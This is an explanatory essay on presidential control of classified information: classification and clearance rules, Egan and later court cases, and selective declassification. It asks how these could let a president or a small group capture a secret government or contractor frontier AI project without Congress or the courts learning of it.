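# Presidential control of classified information and the risk of a captured secret AI project

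## What is classification, and what would capture of a secret AI project mean?

Classification is the marking of government information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, so that rules limit who may see it. In the United States, presidents write most of these rules in executive orders, and the Supreme Court traced their power to do so to the Constitution in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Congress has written few of the rules. The main exception is the law on nuclear weapons information, as Lauren Harper pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). The basic rulebook is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (May 2026) still cited it for the three levels.

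Whoever decides who may see a program also has some say over who can object to it. For decades this concern was mostly about weapons and intelligence operations. It now extends to artificial intelligence, because the government has begun to treat the strongest AI systems as a national security matter and could classify a project to build or run one. The fear is that a president, or a few people around one, might use such a project for their own purposes without the knowledge of Congress, the courts or the government's internal watchdogs. How realistic that is depends a good deal on the procedures that determine who can classify information and who can then see it.

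### How a document becomes secret

Suppose a researcher at a Pentagon laboratory finds that a new AI model can break into the control systems of a power grid, and writes a report about it. If no existing rule covers the subject, she cannot classify the report herself. Only an "original classification authority" can do that: the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, or an official to whom one of them has delegated the power in writing. She can protect the report as if it were already classified and send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

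The official can classify the report only if the government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. The subject must also fall under one of eight headings, two of which would fit here (scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure). Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. "Damage" to national security makes the report Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify the report is supposed to leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level is supposed to choose the lower one. Evidence that a machine can attack a power grid would probably be classified Top Secret. The official then marks the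 report with the level, a name or identifier, a reason and a date for declassification, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five.

After that, anyone who summarises the report must carry its markings over into the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. This is called derivative classification. An agency can also issue a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about a subject and their levels, and staff then apply it to every later test report of the same kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute article says that agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal 2017, more than 800 for each original. Nobody has published a government-wide count since, because the agencies' figures were so poor. One official and one guide could therefore keep nearly all of an AI project's paperwork secret.

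### Who may read it

To read classified information, a person needs a signed nondisclosure agreement, a security clearance and a need to know. A security clearance is the executive's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. A federal agency has to sponsor the person and usually makes the final decision after a background investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* gives 4,243,937 clearance holders for fiscal 2019.

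Because so many people are cleared, access to a particular document depends mostly on need to know, the further requirement that a cleared person's duties call for the information. Whoever holds the document has to check the reader's identity, clearance and need to know, according to a government briefing pamphlet in the archive of The Black Vault. So an analyst of foreign shipbuilding should not be shown the power-grid report, even with a Top Secret clearance. The Obama administration's order ties need to know to "a lawful and authorized governmental function", which should exclude anyone working on something illegal. But the executive branch decides who needs to know, so officials who have persuaded themselves that a project is lawful can decide that everyone working on it needs to know and that its critics do not.

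People need more than a clearance to read some classified information. Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, covers intelligence sources and methods and requires separate approval. A special access program has stricter access rules than its classification level requires and is open only to people on a list. "Unless otherwise authorized by the President", only six officials or their principal deputies can create one: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small" and review the program every year.

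The order gives one outside office access to these programs, the Information Security Oversight Office, which is part of the National Archives and supervises classification. An agency head can limit that access to the office's director and one colleague, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs. Congress has its own reporting rules for special access programs. If the Pentagon put the power-grid report into such a program, only a small group of people might be able to read it.

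### Companies, Congress and judges

Private firms do much of the government's secret work, and the rules for them are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under these rules, a firm becomes a contractor once one of five agencies finds it eligible to hold classified information. Among other things, it must appoint US citizens to run its security and insider-threat programs and submit its key managers for investigation. Its employees must have clearances and a need to know, like anyone else. Contractors can classify information only derivatively, based on a government guide, a contract specification or an already classified source. The government decides what is secret in the first place, even when only the company's engineers understand the material.

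The president, the vice president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance, because the Constitution fixes the qualifications for those offices and a clearance requirement would add another. A Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access by persons outside the Executive Branch*, also exempts judges of the federal appeals and district courts, but not magistrate judges, law clerks or congressional staff, whom the department must first find eligible. For people outside government who need access for a court case or a hearing, even an expedited investigation generally takes 90 days.

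Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, but this doesn't guarantee them access to classified information. The watchdog group POGO, in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, describes members as entitled to such information because of their position. But under the Justice Department's rule, the head of the office that holds the information decides whether releasing it is proper, and the Congressional Research Service says that such information "can be hard for Congress to obtain".

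Members of Congress also have few cleared staff to help them. Each House member may have at most two cleared aides in their personal office, and neither may have access to SCI. Senators also get two, plus a third if they sit on certain committees, and a party leader may grant a waiver. Committees clear their own staff separately. A House member outside the relevant committees who heard rumours of a compartmented AI project would have no personal aide who could read the file, and would have to judge a technical program more or less alone.

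### Why anyone would want an AI project secret

A frontier AI project is an effort to build or run AI systems at least as strong as the strongest now known. Its most valuable product is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and because weights are stored as files, thieves can copy them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without the government's help. One aim of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, as reproduced by Lawfare, is also "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries".

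The other reason for secrecy is that a report on a model's dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into networks or helping to make biological weapons, may give readers much of what they need to do the same. The June order therefore has agencies use a classified process to measure the hacking ability of AI models, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

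These are decent reasons, but acting on them has a drawback. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a single US national project with today's lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under the national project and high under private development. They rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as high under the national project and middling under private development. These ratings are their own judgment, and both work for an institute that wants frontier AI halted altogether, so they could be expected to rate both options poorly. The tradeoff is still plausible, because putting the weights in fewer hands makes them harder to steal but also leaves fewer people in a position to refuse an order.

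Classification was also designed to control who learns information. Executive Order 13526 defines access as the chance "to gain knowledge of classified information", which fits a reader of the power-grid report. But someone with an account on the model itself can put it to work, and the order gives much less guidance on what a properly cleared person may ask a model to do.

### Three forms a secret project could take

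In form A, the government runs the laboratory. It employs or directs the researchers, owns the weights, and can classify both the model and everything written about it. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a project of this kind and notes that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China called for a Manhattan Project-style program to build human-level AI.

In form B, a company does the work under a classified contract. It keeps its staff and buildings, while the government decides what is secret and who gets cleared. The company need not be entirely willing, because the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept contracts for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that, read literally, the Act could allow something close to nationalization, though she adds that this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

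In form C, a company cooperates voluntarily under unpublished terms. It might give officials early access to a model, or run a special version for them, without a classified contract. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary channel for AI developers through what the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls "protected agreements".

The difference matters because of the condition about ownership and control. Weights in a government laboratory plainly meet it, and so do weights that a contractor produces for the government. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers probably do not, however dangerous they are, unless the government takes control of them. In form C, officials can classify their own test results and plans, but ordinary business confidentiality keeps the rest secret. Form C could be the hardest of the three to find, though it may sound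 the mildest, because there may be no classified contract or special access program for an overseer to ask about.

### What capture would be

Executive capture happens when a president or small group directs a project for their own ends and the bodies meant to check the project cannot learn of this or stop it. Writers on national AI projects have raised similar concerns. Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures that such a project must avoid, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants a response plan ready for "internal power grabs". Capture requires both misuse and the absence of a working outside check. A president who misuses a project in full view of Congress is abusing power, but this is not capture, because Congress can respond. A project run for honest purposes is not captured either, though it remains dangerous as long as nobody outside can check it.

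Most secret programs are far from being captured. A special access program for a new aircraft may be known to very few people and still have overseers in Congress who know of it and can act. Such secrecy is lawful, and an AI project could work the same way.

Overclassification is a different problem. Officials usually mark too much secret out of habit or caution, not to hide wrongdoing. The standard they apply, "damage to the national security", is so vague that, in Harper's example, the State Department will approve a document for release and the CIA will overrule it. Overclassification also makes deliberate abuse harder to spot, because one improper marking among tens of millions looks like all the others. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to "conceal violations of law" or to prevent embarrassment, so a captured project that hid its own lawbreaking this way would violate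 the order. But the penalties are administrative, such as reprimand, removal or loss of clearance, and it is largely up to agency heads to impose them. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so how well it restrains subordinates depends largely on their superiors.

A president's routine instructions to an agency are also not capture. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president directed national security agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries. Whether the directive is wise or reckless, the press reported it, and members of Congress who dislike it can legislate.

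The phrase "its own ends" makes the definition hard to apply. A president who captured a project would almost certainly describe its purpose as national security, and might believe it. Motive is hard to prove even when every document is available, and here the documents would be secret. Outsiders have a better chance of establishing whether anyone independent of the president knew what the project was doing, and whether that person had the power to halt it.

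## Where does the president's power to classify come from, and who can limit it?

The Constitution does not mention classification. Government lawyers usually cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to support the president's control of secrets. The case is an odd choice because it began with a laborer who lost his job at a submarine base, and the Court decided it by interpreting the civil service laws.

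### What the Court decided in Egan

Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that maintained Trident nuclear missile submarines. Every job there counted as sensitive, so he needed a clearance, and he could not board a submarine until he had one. The Navy's investigators found convictions for assault and for being a felon in possession of a gun, plus two earlier firearm convictions that he had left off his application. Egan also had a history of drinking problems. He answered that he had paid his debt to society, that he didn't think the form asked about convictions more than seven years old, and that he had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. The Navy denied the clearance in 1983 and then fired him, because he could not hold the job without one.

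A federal employee fired "for cause" can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over dismissals inside the executive branch. In Egan's case, the Board's hearing officer wanted the Navy to justify its decision. The full Board ruled that it had no power to demand this, but a divided appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court took the case to settle whether the Board had authority "by statute" to review the substance of a clearance decision, and held by five votes to three that it did not. The Board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and followed the proper procedures, and whether Egan could have moved to a nonsensitive job.

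Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, which outsiders without expertise are badly placed to check. In the passage that made the case famous, he wrote that the president is commander in chief, and that his authority to classify information and decide who is trustworthy enough to see it flows "primarily" from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Later in the opinion, Blackmun added that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

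Justice White dissented, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall. He agreed that the government has a compelling interest in protecting secrets, but objected that Congress had already written a special procedure for national security dismissals, with written charges and a hearing inside the agency, and the Navy had chosen not to use it. He warned that if agencies could take the ordinary route and still escape review, an employee could lose his livelihood over false accusations, or for reasons unrelated to security, without a guaranteed hearing. The two sides disagreed about what Congress had enacted, but neither suggested that Congress lacked the power to give employees a fuller review.

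### The broad reading and Fisher's reply

A court's holding is the rule it needed to decide the case. Anything else it said is dictum, which does not bind later courts. Egan held only that the civil service statutes did not let the Board review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, which is a narrow holding. Blackmun's remarks about classifying information look like dictum, since nobody in the case disputed whether a document should be secret. His remarks about clearances are harder to dismiss as dictum, because they explain why the usual presumption in favor of review did not apply.

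The Justice Department's brief for the Supreme Court's 1988 term, *American Foreign Service Association, et al., Appellants v. Steven Garfinkel, et al*, cited Egan to support the president's authority to classify information, grant access to it and decide who needs to know it. Moss (1999), an opinion from the acting head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, described classifying information as an exercise of the president's "independent constitutional power". In 2003 another department official went further and told a Senate committee that the president had "exclusive power" over clearances.

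A president with independent power to classify information can do so without asking Congress first. If that power is also exclusive, he can continue even after Congress passes a law to stop him.

Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, made the best-known attack on the exclusive reading. His *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) examined how courts had used the case in more than 180 decisions and argued that many had misunderstood it. The government's own brief in Egan had called the dispute one of "statutory construction" and accepted that courts could review such decisions if Congress unambiguously gave them jurisdiction. At oral argument before the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer agreed that the Board could review procedure. Fisher's main point is that a power to act without a statute is different from a power to act against one. *A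 Critical Look at Navy v. Egan* (Aftergood, 2009) gives an example of how this difference gets lost. In 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft cited the case for the president's power to define what is secret but left out the qualification about Congress.

Fisher worked for Congress and the department works for the president, so neither is a neutral reader. Fisher's reading fits the text better, because "primarily" does not mean "exclusively". But his case is less complete than he makes it sound, because Blackmun's qualification concerns when courts will intervene. It supports the view that Congress can open clearance decisions to review, but does not quite settle whether Congress can itself decide what is secret or who may see it.

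### What if Congress says no?

The standard test for such conflicts comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does. If Congress has been silent, he must rely on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have some authority. If he defies the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

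Some secrecy falls into Jackson's first category. The National Security Act of 1947 made the director of central intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods, and the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret by law. Most classification belongs in the twilight zone, because Congress has largely left the rules to presidents. A classified AI project would probably start there too. Fisher and the Justice Department both accept that the president can act when Congress is silent, so they have little to argue about in these two categories and disagree about the third.

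Executive lawyers can sometimes avoid a direct conflict with Congress through their interpretation of a statute. In 1999, the director of central intelligence argued that the 1947 Act gave him final authority over sources and methods, so a review panel could not overrule him. Moss replied that the Act only requires protection from "unauthorized" disclosure, and a disclosure that the president approves is authorized. That argument favored openness in the dispute, which concerned three documents. But it also means that a law that looks like a command from Congress applies only as far as the president wants it to.

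The Reagan administration required employees to promise never to reveal information that was "classified or classifiable". Their unions objected that "classifiable" could cover material nobody had yet marked. In December 1987, Congress attached a rider, Section 630, to a spending act. It barred agencies from spending money to enforce any secrecy agreement that used the word "classifiable", obstructed employees from communicating with members of Congress, or interfered with Congress's right to obtain executive branch information securely. The administration gave up "classifiable" but fought the other restrictions.

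A diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association, sued along with seven members of Congress. The district court assumed that the government had broken the law but still ruled in its favor, holding that Section 630 unconstitutionally restricted the president's power to protect national security information. That ruling came close to adopting the exclusive reading, but the Supreme Court threw it out in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989) without endorsing either side. The justices sent the case back and told the district court to avoid the constitutional question unless that court had no other way to decide the case. They left open whether Congress can stop a president from silencing employees who want to tell lawmakers about a secret program.

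The president could still win in court even in Jackson's third category. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the executive disregard a statute about how passports describe Jerusalem, because it held that only the president can recognize foreign states. A future administration could argue that control over secrets also belongs to the president alone. The comparison is strained, because the Constitution also gives Congress power to raise armies, make rules for them and pay for them. A law that required the president to inform a few legislators, or to give a fired engineer a hearing, would probably do better in court than one ordering him to grant a particular person a clearance, because it would take less power from him. But this is a guess, since the justices have avoided the question. The president can also veto the bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both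 chambers to override him.

### Withdrawing clearances

While that question remains open, lower courts have made clearance decisions even harder to challenge. The FBI hired Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, in 2003. It revoked his clearance after he failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014. Before a third test in 2018, he admitted that he had been a source for news articles about the bureau's polygraph practices. During the test, he refused to answer further questions about what he had told the media. A review committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him. Lee alleged discrimination and retaliation for protected speech.

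In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to consider any of these claims. Its earlier decisions had already blocked the ones under Title VII, the employment discrimination law, but it had several times put off the hard question of whether Egan also blocks constitutional claims. A few months after Egan, the Supreme Court had let a fired CIA employee press constitutional claims and warned that denying him access to any court would raise a "serious constitutional question". The D.C. Circuit distinguished that case because it concerned a firing, and held that revoking a clearance is a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. It reasoned that a judge could not decide whether the FBI had a bad motive without also deciding whether its reason for revoking the clearance was good enough.

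The ruling still lets employees challenge the methods the government uses to gather information for clearances, as some did in 1993 over questions about drug use and mental health. The judges also confined their reasoning to cases in which Congress has not restricted the president's power. Congress can therefore still make Fisher's argument, even though this decision goes much further than Egan.

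Other courts have been similarly strict. The National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes a 2022 case in which the CIA stopped considering a man for a post after a psychological evaluation. The CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, but the appeals court still refused to review the decision because the evaluation was a judgment of his trustworthiness.

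In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida reached the same result in a case excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026). Kelli-Ann Reilly had spent 26 years at the FBI as a financial analyst. According to her complaint, she told her supervisor that the 2020 election had involved irregularities and that courts might overturn it, and the bureau suspended her clearance within a month. The FBI said she had repeated conspiracy theories and might be open to manipulation. The judge called the allegation of political screening "profoundly troubling" but held that he had no jurisdiction to hear it.

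Since January 2025 the White House has used the same power openly. In March 2025 it announced that it was revoking the clearances of nearly 20 people, including former President Biden and former Vice President Harris, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). The director of national intelligence named 37 more that August. In August 2026 the Pentagon withdrew the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and critic of the administration, and accused him of leaking classified details about Air Force One. Kendall denies the accusation and plans to sue. His lawyer told Military Times that the Pentagon had not said what he supposedly revealed and that its only contact had been a social media post.

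That lawyer, Mark Zaid, specializes in security clearance and whistleblower cases. He lost his own clearance in March 2025, sued, and won in the district court. The government restored his access in January 2026 but appealed.

In March and April 2025, President Trump also signed orders against whole law firms. The orders suspended the clearances of everyone at certain firms, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and threatened their clients' government contracts. He objected to lawyers the firms had hired and cases they had taken. Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued, and four district judges struck the orders down. Nine other firms gave in before those rulings and made deals promising free legal work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. One of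 them, Paul Weiss, already faced an order, which the president withdrew after the firm made its pledge. The other eight were trying to avoid orders of their own.

The Justice Department moved to drop its appeal in the law firms' case on a Monday in March 2026, changed its mind the next day without explanation, and filed its arguments that Friday, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. In May, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit heard the firms' case and Zaid's on the same day. "President Trump is not beneath the law," the government's lawyer told the judges, according to Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). He meant that the president, too, should get the benefit of precedents such as Egan.

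One judge, Cornelia Pillard, asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review such a decision, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and changes to the law by Congress. The possibility of Congress changing the law is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's 2003 claim that the president's power over clearances is exclusive.

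The panel had apparently still not ruled in late November. Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, reported on 19 November that Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, thought the government might go to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals court was divided. The firms' victories stand until the panel rules. Lee is the obvious obstacle for the firms, but they have a reasonable argument for getting around it. An order against everyone at a firm isn't based on a prediction about whether any particular lawyer would leak secrets, so a court could strike it down without second-guessing such a prediction. If the judges reject that argument, a president could use security clearances to punish lawyers for the clients they represent.

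An engineer on a secret AI project who objected to how a president was using a model could lose her clearance, and with it her job and lawful access to the project. If the official reason was that she could no longer be trusted, a court following Lee would not ask whether that was true, although Congress has written separate rules against reprisals for whistleblowing. Courts are more willing to review firings. *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit* (Varona, 2026) reported in November that a federal appeals court had left in place a ruling that let CIA officers appeal their dismissals, which the officers linked to their diversity assignments. An agency that wants to avoid such appeals therefore has a reason to revoke the clearance first.

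### The rules presidents set for themselves

If the courts mostly stay out and Congress has mostly stayed silent, most of the remaining restrictions are ones presidents have imposed on their own subordinates. Truman issued the first modern classification order, and later presidents have replaced it six times. Obama's version, Executive Order 13526, has lasted longer than any since Eisenhower's. Another president could amend or replace it by signing a new order.

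The order lets officials classify information on eight subjects. Two of them, technology and the capabilities of systems, fit AI best. The others are military plans and weapons; information from foreign governments; intelligence activities, including covert action; foreign relations; the protection of nuclear materials and facilities; and weapons of mass destruction. An AI project run for the military or the intelligence agencies could easily fall under several of these subjects.

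The ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking predates Obama's order. Reagan's 1982 order included it and was in force during the Iran-Contra affair. There are some procedures for enforcing the ban. An employee with access to a document can challenge its classification, first inside the agency and then before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from departments such as State, Defense and Justice. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can also order an agency to declassify information it should never have classified.

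This review process could catch a colonel who classified a report to hide his own negligence, but it would be of little use against a president. An agency that loses before the panel or the oversight office can appeal to the president, and Moss described the panel's rulings as advice to him on whether agencies are following his own standards. If an employee challenged a Top Secret classification because they thought the president was using it to hide a crime, the president would still have the final decision, even if the employee had won at every earlier stage.

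### Could the government classify a company's model weights?

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, and officials want its weights kept secret. The model would meet two parts of the order's test no matter who trained it. Its subject qualifies, and officials could easily describe the damage, because a hostile state with the weights could attack the grid. They could defend classifying the weights as Top Secret. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, but this rule would protect a general paper on training methods more than it would protect this model.

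Weights are less obviously "information". The order, written in 2009, does not mention them. It defines information as communicable knowledge or documentary material "regardless of its physical form or characteristics". Nobody can learn how to attack a power grid by reading a list of billions of numbers, so weights are hard to count as knowledge, but a stored file fits well enough as documentary material. The order also requires government ownership, production or control, and the three forms of project differ on this condition.

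In Form A, an official with the right authority can classify the government laboratory's model weights as soon as they exist. Copies would carry the same marking.

In Form B, the company would probably not train a model from scratch. It might take a model it already sells and train it further on classified data under a government contract. The government can classify the new weights because the company produced them for the government. The original weights predate the contract and belong to the company, so they stay unclassified unless the contract gives the government ownership or control of them. The two sets of weights might differ only slightly, but the company could keep selling the original while its staff needed clearances to open the new version. If the original already had the dangerous ability, classifying the new version would protect very little. Officials who cared about secrecy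 would therefore want the contract to cover both.

In form C, the company owns the weights and only lets officials test the model. Testing alone does not put the weights under government control, because the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated these weights. The company could still keep the weights confidential at the government's request, but its employees' duty of secrecy would then come from their employment contracts.

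A president could respond by rewriting the definition to cover any sufficiently dangerous model, but Egan probably would not support that. Blackmun was writing about people who hold "a position in the Executive Branch" and about secrets the government protects "in the course of executive business", and an engineer working on a private company's own product fits neither description. The president would need a statute, most likely the Defense Production Act, though its reach is contested. Without a statute, he would be taking control of private property in the name of national defense, as Truman did with the steel mills.

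## Can a president declassify secrets alone and selectively?

A president who can keep a program secret can usually also choose which parts of it to publish. The written rules for declassification are slow and mostly concern old records. But presidents of both parties have released recent secrets when it suited them, and there is little law on whether they must follow the rules.

### The ordinary procedure

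The Obama administration's order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. The official who classified it can make that decision, as can a successor or supervisor with the right authority or someone the agency has designated. The director of national intelligence can also declassify intelligence material after consulting the agency that produced it.

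Records of lasting historical value lose their classification after 25 years unless an exemption applies. Anyone can also ask an agency to review a particular document, if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it. Sasha Dudding reports in *Spinning Secrets* (2021) that agencies reviewed more than 83 million pages under the 25-year rule in fiscal 2017 and released 55 percent of them. People who asked for a particular document got at least part of it about nine times in ten. But appeals can take a very long time; in fiscal 2019 the interagency appeals panel decided 24 cases and had 1,286 waiting.

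For a recent secret, the more useful provision lets an agency, in "exceptional cases", release information that still qualifies as secret when the public interest in it outweighs the need for secrecy. A federal advisory board reported in 2007 that agencies had rarely used this option under earlier rules and that, when they did, it was more often to publicize their own position. The current order restricts officials' motives for classifying a document but not for releasing one.

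### Do the rules bind the president?

A president who wanted to publish the power-grid report tomorrow could first sign a one-line amendment to Obama's order exempting himself from the procedure, so insisting that he follow it seems pointless. He may not even need the amendment, because he holds classification authority and supervises every official who might have classified the report. The Justice Department has taken this view of executive orders in general. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a department opinion that a president who departs from an order has thereby modified or waived it. Dudding agrees that the procedures bind subordinates and that the president can override them.

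The opposing argument is that an order stays in force until the president changes it, and the people who handle secrets need to know when he has. If he could declassify the report without telling anyone, it would stay in a safe, still marked Top Secret. An engineer who discussed it could still lose her clearance, and the president could decide months later, when it suited him, whether he had declassified it. This argument is stronger as a case for requiring evidence of declassification than for limiting the president's power to declassify. He can probably skip the steps in the order, but he should have to do something that other people can see.

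A president cannot waive statutes by signing an order. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, has its own rules for releasing nuclear secrets. Dudding says a president who revealed the name of an intelligence source might also violate the Espionage Act, though she thinks prosecution is unlikely.

### What the courts have said

In July 2017 President Trump wrote on Twitter that the Washington Post had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to Syrian rebels. The Post had published a story on a secret CIA program to arm them. The New York Times then requested the CIA's records of the program under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents but exempts properly classified ones. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The Times sued, arguing that the president had officially acknowledged the program and thereby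 declassified its existence.

The federal appeals court in New York rejected both arguments, two to one, in *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020). Judge John Walker wrote that an official acknowledgment must be as specific as the information requested, match it, and come through an official and documented disclosure. The president had not mentioned the CIA, and he might only have been describing what the Post had reported. Walker also wrote that "declassification, even by the President, must follow established procedures." The CIA had sworn that nobody had followed them, and the Times could cite no authority for the idea that a president can declassify something by accident.

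Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. He thought the tweet could only be read as acknowledging payments to rebels, and that little was at stake, since the CIA could admit to having records and still try to withhold their contents. A trial judge in Washington had interpreted the tweet the same way, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 2021.

Walker's sentence about procedures is the best support in any court opinion for the view that the order binds the president, but the support is limited. The case concerned an accidental release, and Walker had already found the president's words too vague to release anything. He did not have to consider a president who deliberately orders an agency to publish a file. He also noted that if a president disclosed a covert program clearly enough, the agency would lose its right to stay silent about it, so the courts would not need to ask whether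 the president had declassified it.

The other major case began in August 2022, when FBI agents searched former President Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago in Florida and took about 100 documents with classification markings. A district judge barred investigators from using them until an outside reviewer had examined them. Trump told Fox News that a president can declassify a document "just by saying it's declassified", or even by thinking about it, according to KVIA's *Why an appeals court says Trump’s claims he declassified the Mar-a-Lago documents*. In court, his lawyers suggested only that he might have declassified the documents. They would not offer evidence that he had, because they might need the argument if prosecutors charged him. The reviewer, Judge Raymond Dearie, told them "you can't have your cake and eat it", as quoted in Reason's *The FBI Regains Access to Mar-a-Lago Documents*.

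On 21 September 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, let the investigators resume. The three judges on the case found no evidence that Trump had declassified anything. They called the argument "a red herring" in any case, because declassifying a government document would not make it his personal property. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2022) for 13 October records that the justices refused to change this ruling. Prosecutors charged Trump in 2023 with unlawfully keeping national defense information, an offense that does not depend on whether a document is classified. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because of how the government had appointed the prosecutor, so no court decided what Trump had declassified.

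These cases do not settle whether a president can declassify a document orally, with no written record, or what a former president would have to show to prove that he did. The order does not forbid a president from releasing one document and withholding another that contradicts it, and neither case concerned that kind of selective release.

### Releasing the helpful part

Dudding calls this practice selective declassification. By her definition, officials formally release chosen documents for a political purpose and leave the public with an intentionally misleading impression. A president benefits more from this than from a leak, because he can show the document at a press conference and take credit for openness. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom show an intention to mislead until they see the rest of the file, which may take years.

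The best-documented example is from October 2002, when the intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons days before it voted on going to war. The government also published an unclassified summary, which left out many of the doubts in the estimate. Government nuclear scientists believed that some aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for ordinary rockets. The summary stated that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, and it mentioned the dissent over the tubes only as what "some" believed. Senators could read the full estimate in a secure room. The Washington Post counted only six who did, though 22 later told The Hill that they had. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read both versions and voted against the war.

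On 6 July 2003, after the invasion, the former diplomat Joseph Wilson accused the administration in the New York Times of manipulating the evidence that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Two days later Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, described parts of the estimate to the Times reporter Judith Miller. Libby later testified that Cheney had told him the president approved, and that Cheney's lawyer had advised him that this approval declassified the material. Other White House officials were still trying to get the estimate formally declassified, and Libby did not tell them he had already disclosed parts of it. The White House published eight pages of it on 18 July. President Bush acknowledged in 2006 that he had authorized the disclosure. In 2007 a jury convicted Libby of perjury, obstruction and false statements in the inquiry into who had exposed Wilson's wife as a CIA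 officer. Nobody charged him over the estimate.

Dudding considers the release of the eight pages selective too, because the rest stayed secret until 2004. But the pages included the State Department's view that the uranium claims were "highly dubious", and she concedes they were more balanced than the 2002 summary. Publishing them let anyone read that dissent, which Libby could leave out of a private conversation with one reporter.

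Obama's order may have made it harder for a vice president to declassify secrets alone. In *Obama's New Classification Policy* (2010), emptywheel interprets the order as stopping him from declassifying a CIA officer's identity without the CIA director's assent or written permission. This restriction would not have changed much in 2003, when the president had agreed.

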